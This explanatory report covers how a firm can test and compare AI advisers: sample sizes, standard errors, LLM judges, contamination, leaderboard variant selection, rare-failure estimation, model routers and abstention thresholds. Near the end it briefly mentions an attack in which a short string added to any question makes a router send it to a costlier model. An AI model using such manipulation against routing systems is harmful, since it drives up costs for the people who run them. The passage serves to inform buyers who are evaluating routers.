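When answers can be graded right away, a firm can test each AI adviser and record how well it does before relying on any of them. The record's usefulness depends on how the firm chooses the questions and grades the answers.

### Drawing and grading the questions

The questions should be a random sample of those the firm has faced, such as those in last year's files. Staff who choose questions by hand tend to pick memorable cases, and a model's error rate on those may differ from its rate on routine ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a much larger population, so a score only estimates the model's skill on that population. If a model gets a share a of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(a(1−a)/n). For a score of 95% on 500 questions, this is about one percentage point,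 so the model's true accuracy could be two points higher or lower.

Someone then grades the answers, preferably without knowing which model wrote them and by a standard fixed beforehand. If ten questions concern one contract, a model that misreads the contract may get all ten wrong, so they provide less evidence than ten questions about ten contracts. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one, so the questions provided only as much information as about a ninth as many independent ones. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A reported margin of error of one point should then be between 1.7 and 2.5 points.

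### How many questions it takes

In the running case, adviser A is wrong on 5% of questions and adviser B on 4%. The usual formula for the number of questions each must answer is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1−pA) + pB(1−pB)] / (pA − pB)².

The 1.96 gives a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With these error rates, n is about 6,700 per adviser.

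That figure assumes that the two advisers' errors are unrelated, as they would be if each answered different questions. When both answer the same questions, they often fail on the same hard ones. Suppose they answer 1,000 questions with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 935 | 15 |
| A wrong | 25 | 25 |

Only the 40 questions on which the models differ help show which is better. If their errors were unrelated, they would differ on 86, and the extra disagreements would mostly be noise. With the pattern in the table, about 3,100 shared questions are enough. Miller recommends this paired comparison where possible because it requires nothing extra. Asking each question several times also helps, by averaging out the randomness in a model's answers. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, four answers per question halve the variance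 of the score. Repeats can never cut the variance by more than two-thirds, because the score still depends on which questions were drawn.

Even 3,100 questions may be too many. The firm's senior specialist has time to write correct answers to about 200 a year, so the full set would take more than 15 years. Old cases with known outcomes can help, such as tax returns that an auditor has since examined.

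The firm may also not need that much certainty. If changing adviser costs almost nothing, it can choose the one with the better score. Given the pattern in the table, B would score higher about 76% of the time on 200 shared questions and about 94% of the time on 1,000, counting half the ties as wins for B. A test can therefore be worth running even if its result falls well short of statistical significance, as long as nobody later quotes that result as proof.

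If an adviser's true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n questions is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 correct answers in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. The same calculation gives the figure of 700 correct answers for a firm that wants to drop its checks once the rate is below 0.43%. If the adviser makes one error, the test needs about 1,100 questions instead. Good advisers will often fail the 700-question test, since one with a true error rate of 0.2%, less than half the limit, has only a 25% chance of making no errors.

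### The luck of the top-ranked model

Comparing many models at once also tends to make the top scorer look better than it is. Suppose 20 models are all right 95% of the time, and each answers 500 questions. Their scores will differ by luck, and the highest score will average about 96.8%, because the highest of 20 independent draws lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. A firm using adviser A would compare the top scorer's 3.2% error rate with its current 5% and expect to save $3.6m a year by switching, but it would save nothing. The effect is smaller if the models tend to fail on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the highest score would average about 96.3%.

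Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this inflation on 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling the result to the size of the full benchmark, they estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The largest overestimate was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

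On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, two of 173 entries shared first place with 79.2% in early 2026. Xu and colleagues estimated that 0.9 points of this score were due to luck, so they lowered both scores to 78.3%. They also found that the test could not reliably separate a leading group of 13 entries. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Smaller gaps further down a ranking are no more reliable. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

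A buyer can remove most of the luck from the winning model's score by testing the model again on new questions. The second score is an unbiased estimate because it wasn't used to choose the winner. Xu and colleagues simulated this by picking winners on half of each benchmark and rescoring them on the other half. The two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points, and their correction reduced the difference to 0.73.

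### Judges that can rank models but not vet answers

Grading thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many testers have another language model do it. Such a judge can be useful for ranking models even if its individual verdicts are unreliable. Suppose it is right 75% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. From a model with 95% accuracy, it passes

0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5%

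of the answers. From a model with 90% accuracy, it passes 70%. With 10,000 answers from each model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.64 points, so a gap of 2.5 points is clear. A single verdict is worth far less. When this judge rejects an answer from the better model, the answer is still right 86% of the time. Used as a check on adviser A, it would reject 275 of the year's 1,000 answers, more than the specialist has time to replace.

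The judge halves every gap in accuracy, so it takes many more answers to tell similar advisers apart. A and B would have pass rates of 72.5% and 73%, and distinguishing them would take about 124,000 answers from each, compared with 6,700 for a grader who makes no mistakes. The judge's false alarms greatly outnumber the advisers' real errors. A cheap judge is therefore best for comparing advisers whose accuracy differs noticeably, but the last few a careful buyer is choosing between are usually close in accuracy.

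Testing more answers does not correct for a biased judge. Suppose the judge favors the weaker model's style and passes 80% of that model's right answers instead of 75%. The weaker model's pass rate rises to 74.5%, above the better model's 72.5%, and a larger test only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. A bias that affects all systems equally distorts the ranking much less. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found that language models marked far more documents as relevant than people did, but they did so for every search system, so the order of the systems barely changed.

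*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 48 judges ranked 63 systems. Each judge scored the systems' answers to 500 instructions, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. The best judge put about 91% of pairs of systems in the same order as the voters did. Judges that did better on a standard test of judging individual answers did not always rank systems better. Some small models trained specifically to score answers ranked systems as well as much larger general models. Bias towards particular systems harmed the rankings. Most judges strongly favoured a model called Athene-70B and often put it first, while an older version of GPT-4 that the voters ranked 27th had a median rank of 38th among the judges.

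Newer judges still have this problem. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five models judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine systems. They agreed with the voters on individual contests only slightly more than chance would produce, with a median kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The accuracy of their rankings varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the voters' order, two larger Claude models each got 30 right, and GPT-6 Luna got 21, little better than guessing.

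Han and Kim also measured how many verdicts a judge needed to reach the voters' conclusion reliably, using 23 pairs on which the voters had a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while the human votes needed 50 or more on eight. Luna failed on 16 pairs even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts. These results are consistent with judges like Haiku being less noisy than single voters and judges like Luna being biased. But users of the site vote for the answer they prefer, which is not always the correct one, so a firm buying tax advice would have to test its judge against a specialist's grades.

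The number of possible grades also matters. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that a judge which behaves the same way towards every model can rank them correctly using two grades, such as right and wrong, but that this isn't guaranteed with three or more. With two grades, a better model always gets a higher pass rate, but adding a "partly right" grade can make the order depend on which grades the judge confuses.

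To decide whether to keep its checks, the firm needs to know an adviser's error rate as well as its rank. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to test the error rate with a small set of human grades and a large set of verdicts from a judge. The human grades are used to estimate the judge's catch rate s and false alarm rate f. The judge should then reject a share f + (s − f)·p of the answers from an adviser with error rate p. The judge above would reject 27.5% of answers at an error rate of 5% and 27% at 4%.

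But f has to be known very precisely. An estimate from 200 correct answers has a standard error of about three points, six times the gap between those two figures. Feng and colleagues tighten the pass mark to allow for this uncertainty. They also work out when adding the judge's verdicts works better than using the human grades alone, and find that it doesn't when the judge is poor.

### What spoils a record

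The test questions may have been in a model's training data. If a model gets 90% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 92%, and the test will understate its error rate by a fifth. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models on published hospital cases. It warns that some of the models may have already been exposed to the cases, and that this matters most when comparing their accuracy. Questions from the firm's own files are safer, provided the firm has never published them or sent them to a vendor that trains on customers' data.

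Developers can also choose which results the public sees. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million Chatbot Arena contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that the site let some developers test many model variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Developers whose models appeared often also collected more of the site's data, which they could use for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

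Arena, as the site is now called, replied that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that repeated scores for the same model differed only within the margin of error. But a developer still gains an advantage by choosing its highest-scoring variant. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true rating, which is roughly the margin of error.

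The tested model may not be the one on sale. Meta's ranked entry was a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to please voters, according to a statement from Arena quoted by Willison (2025). Under Arena's April 2026 policy, an unreleased model's score remains preliminary until the model is publicly released. The developer must also give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days, or the model loses its place in the ranking until it is tested again.

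Vendors may replace a model without changing its name. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested an OpenAI model under the name "chat-latest", which points to whichever version OpenAI currently assigns to it, so nobody can be sure of repeating their test on the same model. A firm should ask for a fixed version where the vendor offers one, and otherwise rerun a set of questions regularly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* first compares a model with itself to measure how much its answers vary by chance, then compares its answers to the same questions at two times. About 550 questions per run give an 80% chance of noticing that an error rate has doubled from 4% to 8%, even without pairing the two runs' answers to each question. Noticing a rise from 4% to 5% would take thousands.

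### When people ask the questions

Test questions are usually clearer than the ones people ask. Hua and colleagues report the main result of a randomised trial by Bean and co-authors (2026) with 1,298 members of the public. On their own, the language models identified the right medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios, an error rate of 5.1%, which is almost the same as adviser A's. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. A model's accuracy on complete, well-worded questions can therefore be a very poor guide to the quality of the advice that users end up acting on.

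Newer models still have trouble when a patient's first message is vague. Hua and colleagues wrote four cases in which a patient begins with a short, harmless-sounding message, such as one about vomiting and possible food poisoning, and reveals the danger later. In 9 of 12 conversations with three models available in July 2026, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness at the start, though the patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin. Adding a short instruction to ask questions first lowered the count from 9 to 0. Four cases are too few to estimate how often patients would come to harm, but they show that a small change in setup can change how an adviser behaves.

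A test can also make models look worse than they are. Hua and colleagues report that in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, OpenAI's health feature advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined failures of this kind and found that natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 points. In one case, changing only the required answer format raised a model's accuracy from 0% to 100%.

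In other recent trials, people were much more accurate with AI help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a model gave the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. But people helped by a model often still do worse than the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found this for many novices using frontier models, and *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two trials in which physicians working with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.

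These studies used different people and tasks from Bean's, so they cannot show how far the gap has closed. Physicians and medical students also know which symptoms to mention, and most patients do not. A sensible approach for the firm is to have its own staff ask each adviser the test questions in their own words, then grade what the staff would have done next.

### Failures too rare to count

Ordinary testing is impractical when a ruinous answer comes only once in 10,000 questions. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is no higher than that takes 30,000 answers without a ruinous error, or 30 years of the firm's questions. A firm can test far fewer if it knows which kinds of question are dangerous. Suppose ruinous errors arise only in questions about cross-border mergers, which make up 2% of the total. If the model answers 600 of these without a ruinous error, its failure rate on them is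 shown to be below 0.5%, which is equivalent to one in 10,000 across all questions. This smaller test is enough only if the other 98% of questions are as harmless as the firm believes.

Researchers have developed ways to concentrate the effort automatically. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It splits the path to a failure into stages and multiplies the chances of passing from each stage to the next. A one-in-a-million failure might consist of six stages, each with a chance of one in ten, which a modest sample can estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) monitor a model's answers as they form and devote more of the sampling to partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. They identify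 these answers from the model's internal activity, which most customers of a commercial model can't see. With either method, testers must also describe a failure before they can look for it, so they won't find a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses an ordinary test set to estimate how likely a model is to produce a given bad behaviour on each question, even if that chance is tiny. It then uses the pattern among the highest of these chances to forecast how high the chance will get across a much larger set of questions. This can reveal a danger that counting failures would miss, since a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a question may still answer it correctly in every test. But the forecast covers only questions of the same kind. A firm that has tested an adviser on domestic tax returns needs a new test if it starts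 using the adviser for foreign ones.

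## Choosing a different model for each question

In tests, the model with the best overall score is often not the best at every task, as Ahuja found with account reconciliations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 small models on 15 sets of questions in *LLMRouterBench*, and Qwen3-8B had the highest average. It solved 46 of 60 contest mathematics problems, while Qwen2.5-Coder solved one. But Qwen2.5-Coder did better on short programming tasks, getting 76% right compared with 55% for Qwen3-8B. A firm that keeps both models can use a router to send each question to the more suitable one.

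### How a router decides

Most routers start by turning the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for questions with similar meanings. They then estimate each model's chance of answering correctly and send the question to the model with the highest estimate. If price matters, the router picks the model with the highest value of

(estimated chance of being right) − λ × (price of the answer),

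where λ sets how much accuracy the user will give up to save a dollar.

A simple way to estimate each adviser's chance of being right is to look up how it did on similar past questions. If adviser A got 17 of the 20 most similar questions right and adviser B got 19, the router picks B. This method, called nearest-neighbour routing, needs only a store of graded answers. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found nearest-neighbour routing about as accurate as routers built on trained neural networks. The five best methods were only 0.22 percentage points apart on average.

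The computer scientist John Rice described the general problem in 1976 and called it algorithm selection. He proposed using measurable features of each case to choose among programs that solve the same kind of problem but do well on different cases. SATzilla, a system from the 2000s, did this for programs that test whether a logical formula can be true. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, apply the same framework to language models but warn that the comparison is incomplete. Algorithm selection often uses stable features and performance data, whereas a router, which chooses a model for each question, has to work from the question's meaning, and many models may score the same on it.

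A cascade calls a cheap model first, then uses its answer to determine whether to call a stronger one. In the version of the FrugalGPT cascade that Li and colleagues tested, a scoring program rates the cheap model's answer, and the stronger model takes over if the score is too low. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, AutoMix, which keeps the small model's draft if a verification step finds it reliable. A cascade saves money when the cheap model's answer and the scoring together cost less than the stronger-model calls they replace.

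Cascades are therefore a form of answer checking in which a stronger model replaces the rejected answers. Suppose, in the running example, that the firm applies its $500 check to A's answers and sends the 130 rejected ones to B instead of the senior specialist. B makes half of the same errors as A, so it corrects only about half of the 35 wrong answers that the check caught. With the 15 errors that the check missed and one or two new ones from B, about 34 errors remain, and the yearly total is $7.3m. This is less than the $8.0m for B alone but twice the $3.63m for checking A's answers and sending the rejected ones to the specialist.

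### Measuring what a router could gain

A router improves accuracy only if it beats the single best model, the one with the highest average score in the pool. No router can score higher than the oracle, an imaginary selector that knows in hindsight which model was right on each question. The headroom is the oracle's score minus the single best model's score. An example with three models and six questions shows how these measures work.

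| Question | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Router's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | Z, right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | Y, right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | X, right |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong | X, right |
| 5 | wrong | right | wrong | Y, right |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | right | Y, wrong |
| Total right | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

X is the single best model, with four right answers. Someone gets every question right, so the oracle scores six and the headroom is two questions. The share of the gap that the router closes is

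(router − single best) / (oracle − single best) = (5 − 4) / (6 − 4) = 50%.

If the router had also sent questions 3 and 4 to Y, it would have scored three and closed −50% of the gap, so the firm would have done better to use X for everything.

In the firm's test of 1,000 shared questions, B was wrong on 40, and A was also wrong on 25 of those. A perfect router would therefore remove 15 of B's errors and cut the yearly cost from $8.0m to $5.0m. Even this router, which is impossible to build, would cost the firm more than checking A's answers. It can't help when both advisers are wrong, so it removes only 37.5% of B's errors, whereas the check catches 70%.

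### How much of the gap routers close

*LLMRouterBench*, published in January 2026, covers 21 datasets and 33 models. In its comparison of 13 large models, GPT-5 was the best single model, though newer models have since overtaken it. The most accurate router beat GPT-5 by about 4%, and routing matched its accuracy at a cost that was, at best, 31.7% lower. Several other routers did worse than GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% lower, even though it could choose GPT-5.

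These gains are relative, so a 4% gain on GPT-5's average of 65.6% over ten datasets is about 2.6 points. Much of that gain may come from recognising broad types of task. Based on Li and colleagues' published scores, using the best model for each dataset would raise the average to 68.8%. About three-fifths of that increase comes from one dataset of software repairs, on which GPT-5 scored 16% and two other models scored 35%.

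The 20 small models left more room for improvement. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) reports average scores of 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router and 91.6% for the oracle. The best router closed about 17% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Assigning each dataset its best model in hindsight would have scored 73.1%, more than any of the routers. In the running case, a router that closed 17% of the gap between B and the oracle would remove two or three errors a year and save about $0.5m.

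RouteabilityBench, the test that Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues released with their study, includes 66 models and four benchmarks. Their basic router predicted each model's score from the question's embedding with a simple statistical method. They fitted it on about half the questions and tested it on a fifth, using 30 splits.

| Benchmark | Single best model | Headroom | Models sharing the top score on a typical question | Share of gap closed |
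|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (advanced mathematics) | 72.2% | 20.0 points | 36% | +0.08 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 80.3% | 19.3 points | 55% | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 90.3% | 9.1 points | 76% | −0.15 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 95.1% | at most 4.9 points | 88% | −0.32 |

On three of the four benchmarks, a user would have done better with the single best model than with the router. On GPQA, the router scored about 2.4 points lower. More elaborate embeddings and other statistical methods changed some results, but none beat the single best model on every benchmark.

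The positive result on Omni-MATH is also uncertain because it was one of nine comparisons. If none of nine independent comparisons had a real effect, at least one would look significant 37% of the time. The router's lead of 1.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.5) looks significant by itself, but after Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the p-value was 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. They downgraded the claim that the router beat the single best model.

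### Why routers miss the right model

When many models tie for the best score on a question, a router learns little about which one to prefer. On a typical IFEval question, 88% of the models share the top score. Only 1.1% of the GPQA questions, about five out of 446, had a single best model. On Omni-MATH, 8.4% of questions did, partly because answers can receive five different scores instead of just right or wrong. Coarse scores create ties by giving a thorough answer and a barely adequate one the same mark.

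Ties between models can also spoil a router's training data. Some designers train a router to name the "correct" model for each question, and when several models tie for the top score, they label one at random as correct. If 50 models tie, a router that always picks one of them will match the label only 2% of the time, so training treats nearly all of its good choices as mistakes. Predicting each model's score separately avoids this problem.

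The choice of model matters most on the minority of questions that few models answer correctly. In *LLMRouterBench*, 410 test questions, about 12% of the total, had at most three of the 20 small models answer them correctly. Two leading routers, Avengers and EmbedLLM, got 24.6% and 23.2% of these right. Picking a model at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time, so the routers beat chance but still missed about three in four. Lu, Zhang and colleagues found that such hard questions made up between 9% and 43% of their benchmarks and accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle. Routers mostly sent these questions to the models with the best overall records, as they did with easy ones, although the models that got them right were spread across the pool.

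A router can learn to pick the same model for almost every question. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes routers trained on general instructions, for which the smallest model was the right choice 79.3% of the time. The routers learned to pick that model almost every time, which made them look 79% accurate. On medical exam questions they scored 39.2%, while the oracle scored about 83%.

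New kinds of question are even harder to route. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) tested routers on questions from outside their training data, and none beat the single best model when price did not count.

### Why the oracle is out of reach

Part of the gap is luck that no router could predict. Suppose 66 models all guess at random on a four-option question. The chance that all of them are wrong is 0.75⁶⁶, or about six in a billion, so the oracle would score almost 100%. Yet each model would be right only 25% of the time, and no router could do better, because nothing in the question indicates which model will guess correctly. Even with ten models, at least one would be right 94% of the time. The oracle's 99.6% on GPQA, with 66 real models and four options per question, probably includes many lucky guesses.

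*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) separates this luck from real differences between models. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so Chen used 30 answers from each of 11 models to estimate each model's chance of being right on each question. An ideal router would know these chances but choose without seeing the models' answers. Assuming those answers vary independently, the oracle outscored the ideal router by 0.4 points on school mathematics, 3.5 points on harder mathematics and 5.1 points on difficult science questions.

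Headroom also shrinks when one model is already very good. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the best model was right 96.1% of the time, and picking the model with the best estimated chance on each problem would have scored 97.4%. Perfect knowledge of those chances would have removed a third of the best model's errors. With only one answer per model, the oracle's score could have been anywhere from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answers were kept.

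Random variation between runs doesn't explain the whole gap, however. Lu, Zhang and colleagues repeated one of their tests and counted a model as right on a question only if most of its ten answers were right. The oracle's score fell by one point, from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap remained. But repeating the test can't detect a model that makes the same lucky guess every time, and it doesn't show that a router could have predicted the model's success from the question.

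Shihab and colleagues compared the oracle with routers that chose a model before seeing any answers. With eight small models on four benchmarks, the oracle beat the single best model by 9.7 to 30.7 points. The most accurate routers closed 7.5% to 14.4% of that gap. After correcting for having picked the best of 11 policies, the researchers could not rule out that the true gain was zero. They stress that a router's failure doesn't prove that a question contains no useful clues, since a better method might find them.

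### When routing pays off

Routing works best when the differences between models follow broad, visible categories. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 recent models 294 questions of seven types, in English, Hindi and Korean, and ran the test twice. Claude Opus 5, the best single model, was right both times on 245 questions. At least one other model was right both times on 29 of the remaining 49, and assigning each type of question to its best model recovered 21 of those 29. Lee's preferred table for assigning questions to models, which was also based on language and price, got 262 questions right for $3.33, compared with $7.69 for Claude Opus 5.

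Using that table removed about a third of the best model's errors without a trained router. But Lee chose the models and measured the gain on the same 294 questions, so some of the gain probably came from models that ranked first in their category by luck. A firm could avoid this problem by building the table from last year's questions and testing it on this year's. Each type of question in Lee's test also came from a single source, and real requests are less neatly sorted.

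A small, well-chosen pool is usually enough. Li and colleagues found that the oracle gained less from each extra model, and that a few models with high average scores could beat a larger random selection. Choosing models mainly for their differences can lower the router's score. On Omni-MATH, Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues found that the router closed a larger share of its pool's gap with eight models chosen for contrasting strengths than with the eight strongest models. But it scored 8 points lower with the contrasting models, because they were weaker.

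Trained routers look better on some benchmarks. A survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), cites results from RouterEval, a large collection of model scores, in which capable routers beat the single best model. When Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues tried their own simple router on 12 RouterEval tasks, it came out ahead on nine and nearest-neighbour routing on only three, and the combined result was not statistically significant.

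Most routing research aims to save money, and the evidence that routing can do this is stronger. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) switched between a faster model and a slower one that reasons at length, using 12–19% less computation than a random mix of the two with the same error rate. But *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) found that with a well-chosen set of models, sending difficult questions to the stronger model was no more accurate than random routing at the same cost.

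The savings matter mainly to organisations that ask many questions and lose little from each error. In *LLMRouterBench*, GPT-5 cost $416 for 12,446 questions, or about 3 cents each. Cutting that by 31.7% would save the firm in the running case about $11 a year, whereas one error costs it $200,000. A company that handles 100 million simple requests a year would save about $1m.

### What to ask before trusting a router

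A seller should compare the router with the single best model, chosen by its record on separate questions. Feng, Yu and colleagues report that learned routers improved on the "strongest fixed-model baseline" by 14.6%, but that baseline always used the largest model, which was not the best. They also tested always picking the model with the highest rating from past comparisons. This rule averaged 44.7 across their main tests, close to the best learned router's 45.5. On the general text questions, however, the rule scored 64.2 and the best learned router scored 80.6, so routing may have helped there.

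The router should also beat a plain table that assigns each type of task to one model, since the table is cheaper and easier to inspect. This comparison needs new questions from the buyer's own files. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* warns that a router can do well on a mixture of public benchmarks by recognising which benchmark each question came from. That would not help with a firm's own questions, which don't come from a benchmark.

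Detecting a small gain from routing takes a large test. When Lee ran the same models on the same questions with the same settings, 5.37% of the individual results changed between runs. Five different models came first across ten reasonable ways of scoring, so even the baseline was uncertain. Suppose a router closes a quarter of the 1.5-point gap between B and the oracle, and its choices change the result on 1% of questions. The firm would need about 5,600 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, nearly twice as many as it needs to tell A from B.

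Buyers should also ask what happens when the models change. In RouteabilityBench, removing all of OpenAI's models changed the verdict on whether Omni-MATH suited routing, and removing xAI's did the same for IFEval. A router's record therefore applies only to the pool of models it was tested with, just as an adviser's record applies only to one version and setup. Outsiders may also interfere with routing. The survey describes an attack in which adding a short string of text to any question makes a router send that question to the more expensive model.

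If several models work on different steps of the same task, the buyer should test the combination. In *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026) used one model to plan how to answer each question and another to search for information and solve it. With Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles, the system answered 31.7% of questions correctly. With Ministral 3 8B, a much smaller model, as the planner and Opus as the solver, it answered 74.3% correctly. As the planner, Opus often answered from memory instead of planning, and the solver then didn't use its search tools. A router that chose models by their individual records would have picked the wrong planner.

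### When some errors cost far more than others

Most routers treat all errors alike and maximise average accuracy, or accuracy minus a price penalty weighted by λ. *RADE* (2026) argues that neither benchmark accuracy nor the cost per call shows what a completed answer costs, and that spending should depend on how likely and how harmful an error is. A single value of λ can't do this. If a cheaper model saves 1 cent on a question where an error costs $200,000, it is worth using only if it raises the chance of error by less than one in 20 million. Where an error costs $1, the same saving can justify up to one extra error in every 100 answers.

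Like a ranking by number of errors, a router that counts errors can choose the wrong model if the model with fewer errors makes much more serious ones.

A few researchers try to limit bad outcomes. *R2V Agent* (2026) trains a router to decide when a small model should hand a step over to a larger one. Training gives extra weight to the worst results, so that the router avoids policies that are cheap on average but sometimes fail catastrophically. *RACER* (2026) returns a set of models instead of one, to control the risk of leaving out every model that can answer correctly. Someone must then choose among their answers, so the answers still need checking. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* keeps the overall error rate below a chosen limit in its test of language models, but it counts trivial and ruinous errors equally.

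Even a router trained to weigh errors by the harm they cause would need examples of ruinous errors to learn which model to avoid. Such errors are usually too rare to appear in a firm's graded questions.

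## Letting the model decline to answer

A router sends every question to some model, even when no model is likely to answer correctly. If the adviser can decline, a person can take the question instead. In selective prediction, a system answers only when a confidence estimate passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

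A model's accuracy on the questions it answers is misleading without the share of questions it answers, and vice versa. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all questions, the first answers about 5% correctly and 0.05% wrongly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% wrongly. The second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it kept only its most confident 5% of answers. Finding out which model is better at declining the questions it would get wrong requires comparing their error rates when both answer the same share of questions.

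### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows the error rate at every level of coverage. A tester draws one by grading a set of answers, sorting them by confidence and calculating the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. The table gives an invented curve for adviser A, based on 1,000 graded answers, 50 of them wrong. The last column allows for luck in the grading sample, as explained below.

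| Answers kept | Errors among them | Selective risk | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| 900 most confident | 29 | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 800 most confident | 16 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 700 most confident | 9 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 600 most confident | 5 | 0.8% | 2.2% |

If the confidence score were useless, the risk would stay at about 5% however many answers the firm withheld. With a perfect score, the firm could bring the risk to zero by withholding 50 answers. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area means a better system.

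### When declining costs less than answering

Let q be the chance that a particular answer is wrong, C the cost of an error and d the average cost of declining. Answering costs q·C on average, so the adviser should answer only if q·C < d, or

q < d/C.

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones.

Suppose that an expert answers the questions A declines, charges $2,000 for each, and gets 3% of them wrong. The cost of declining, d, includes those errors, so it is $2,000 + 0.03 × $200,000 = $8,000. A should then decline whenever its chance of error is above 4%. A firm that left out the expert's errors would set the limit at 1% and pay for many referrals that made its advice worse.

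In the table, 21 of the 100 least confident answers are wrong, followed by 13 of the next 100, 7 of the next 100 and 4 of the next 100. By Chow's rule, the firm should refer the first 300 of these questions, and it does equally well whether or not it refers the next 100.

The limit falls as the cost of an error, C, rises. It equals $2,000/C + 0.03, which is 13% when an error costs $20,000 and just over 3% when it costs $5m. It never falls below the expert's own error rate of 3%, because declining a question only helps if the expert is more likely than the model to get it right.

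Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, derive a more general version, in which declining a right answer can cost more or less than declining a wrong one. The system should answer when its confidence exceeds

(gain from withholding a wrong answer) / (gain from withholding a wrong answer + gain from giving a right one).

In the running case, these gains are $192,000 and $8,000, so A needs a confidence of 96%, which is the same limit as before.

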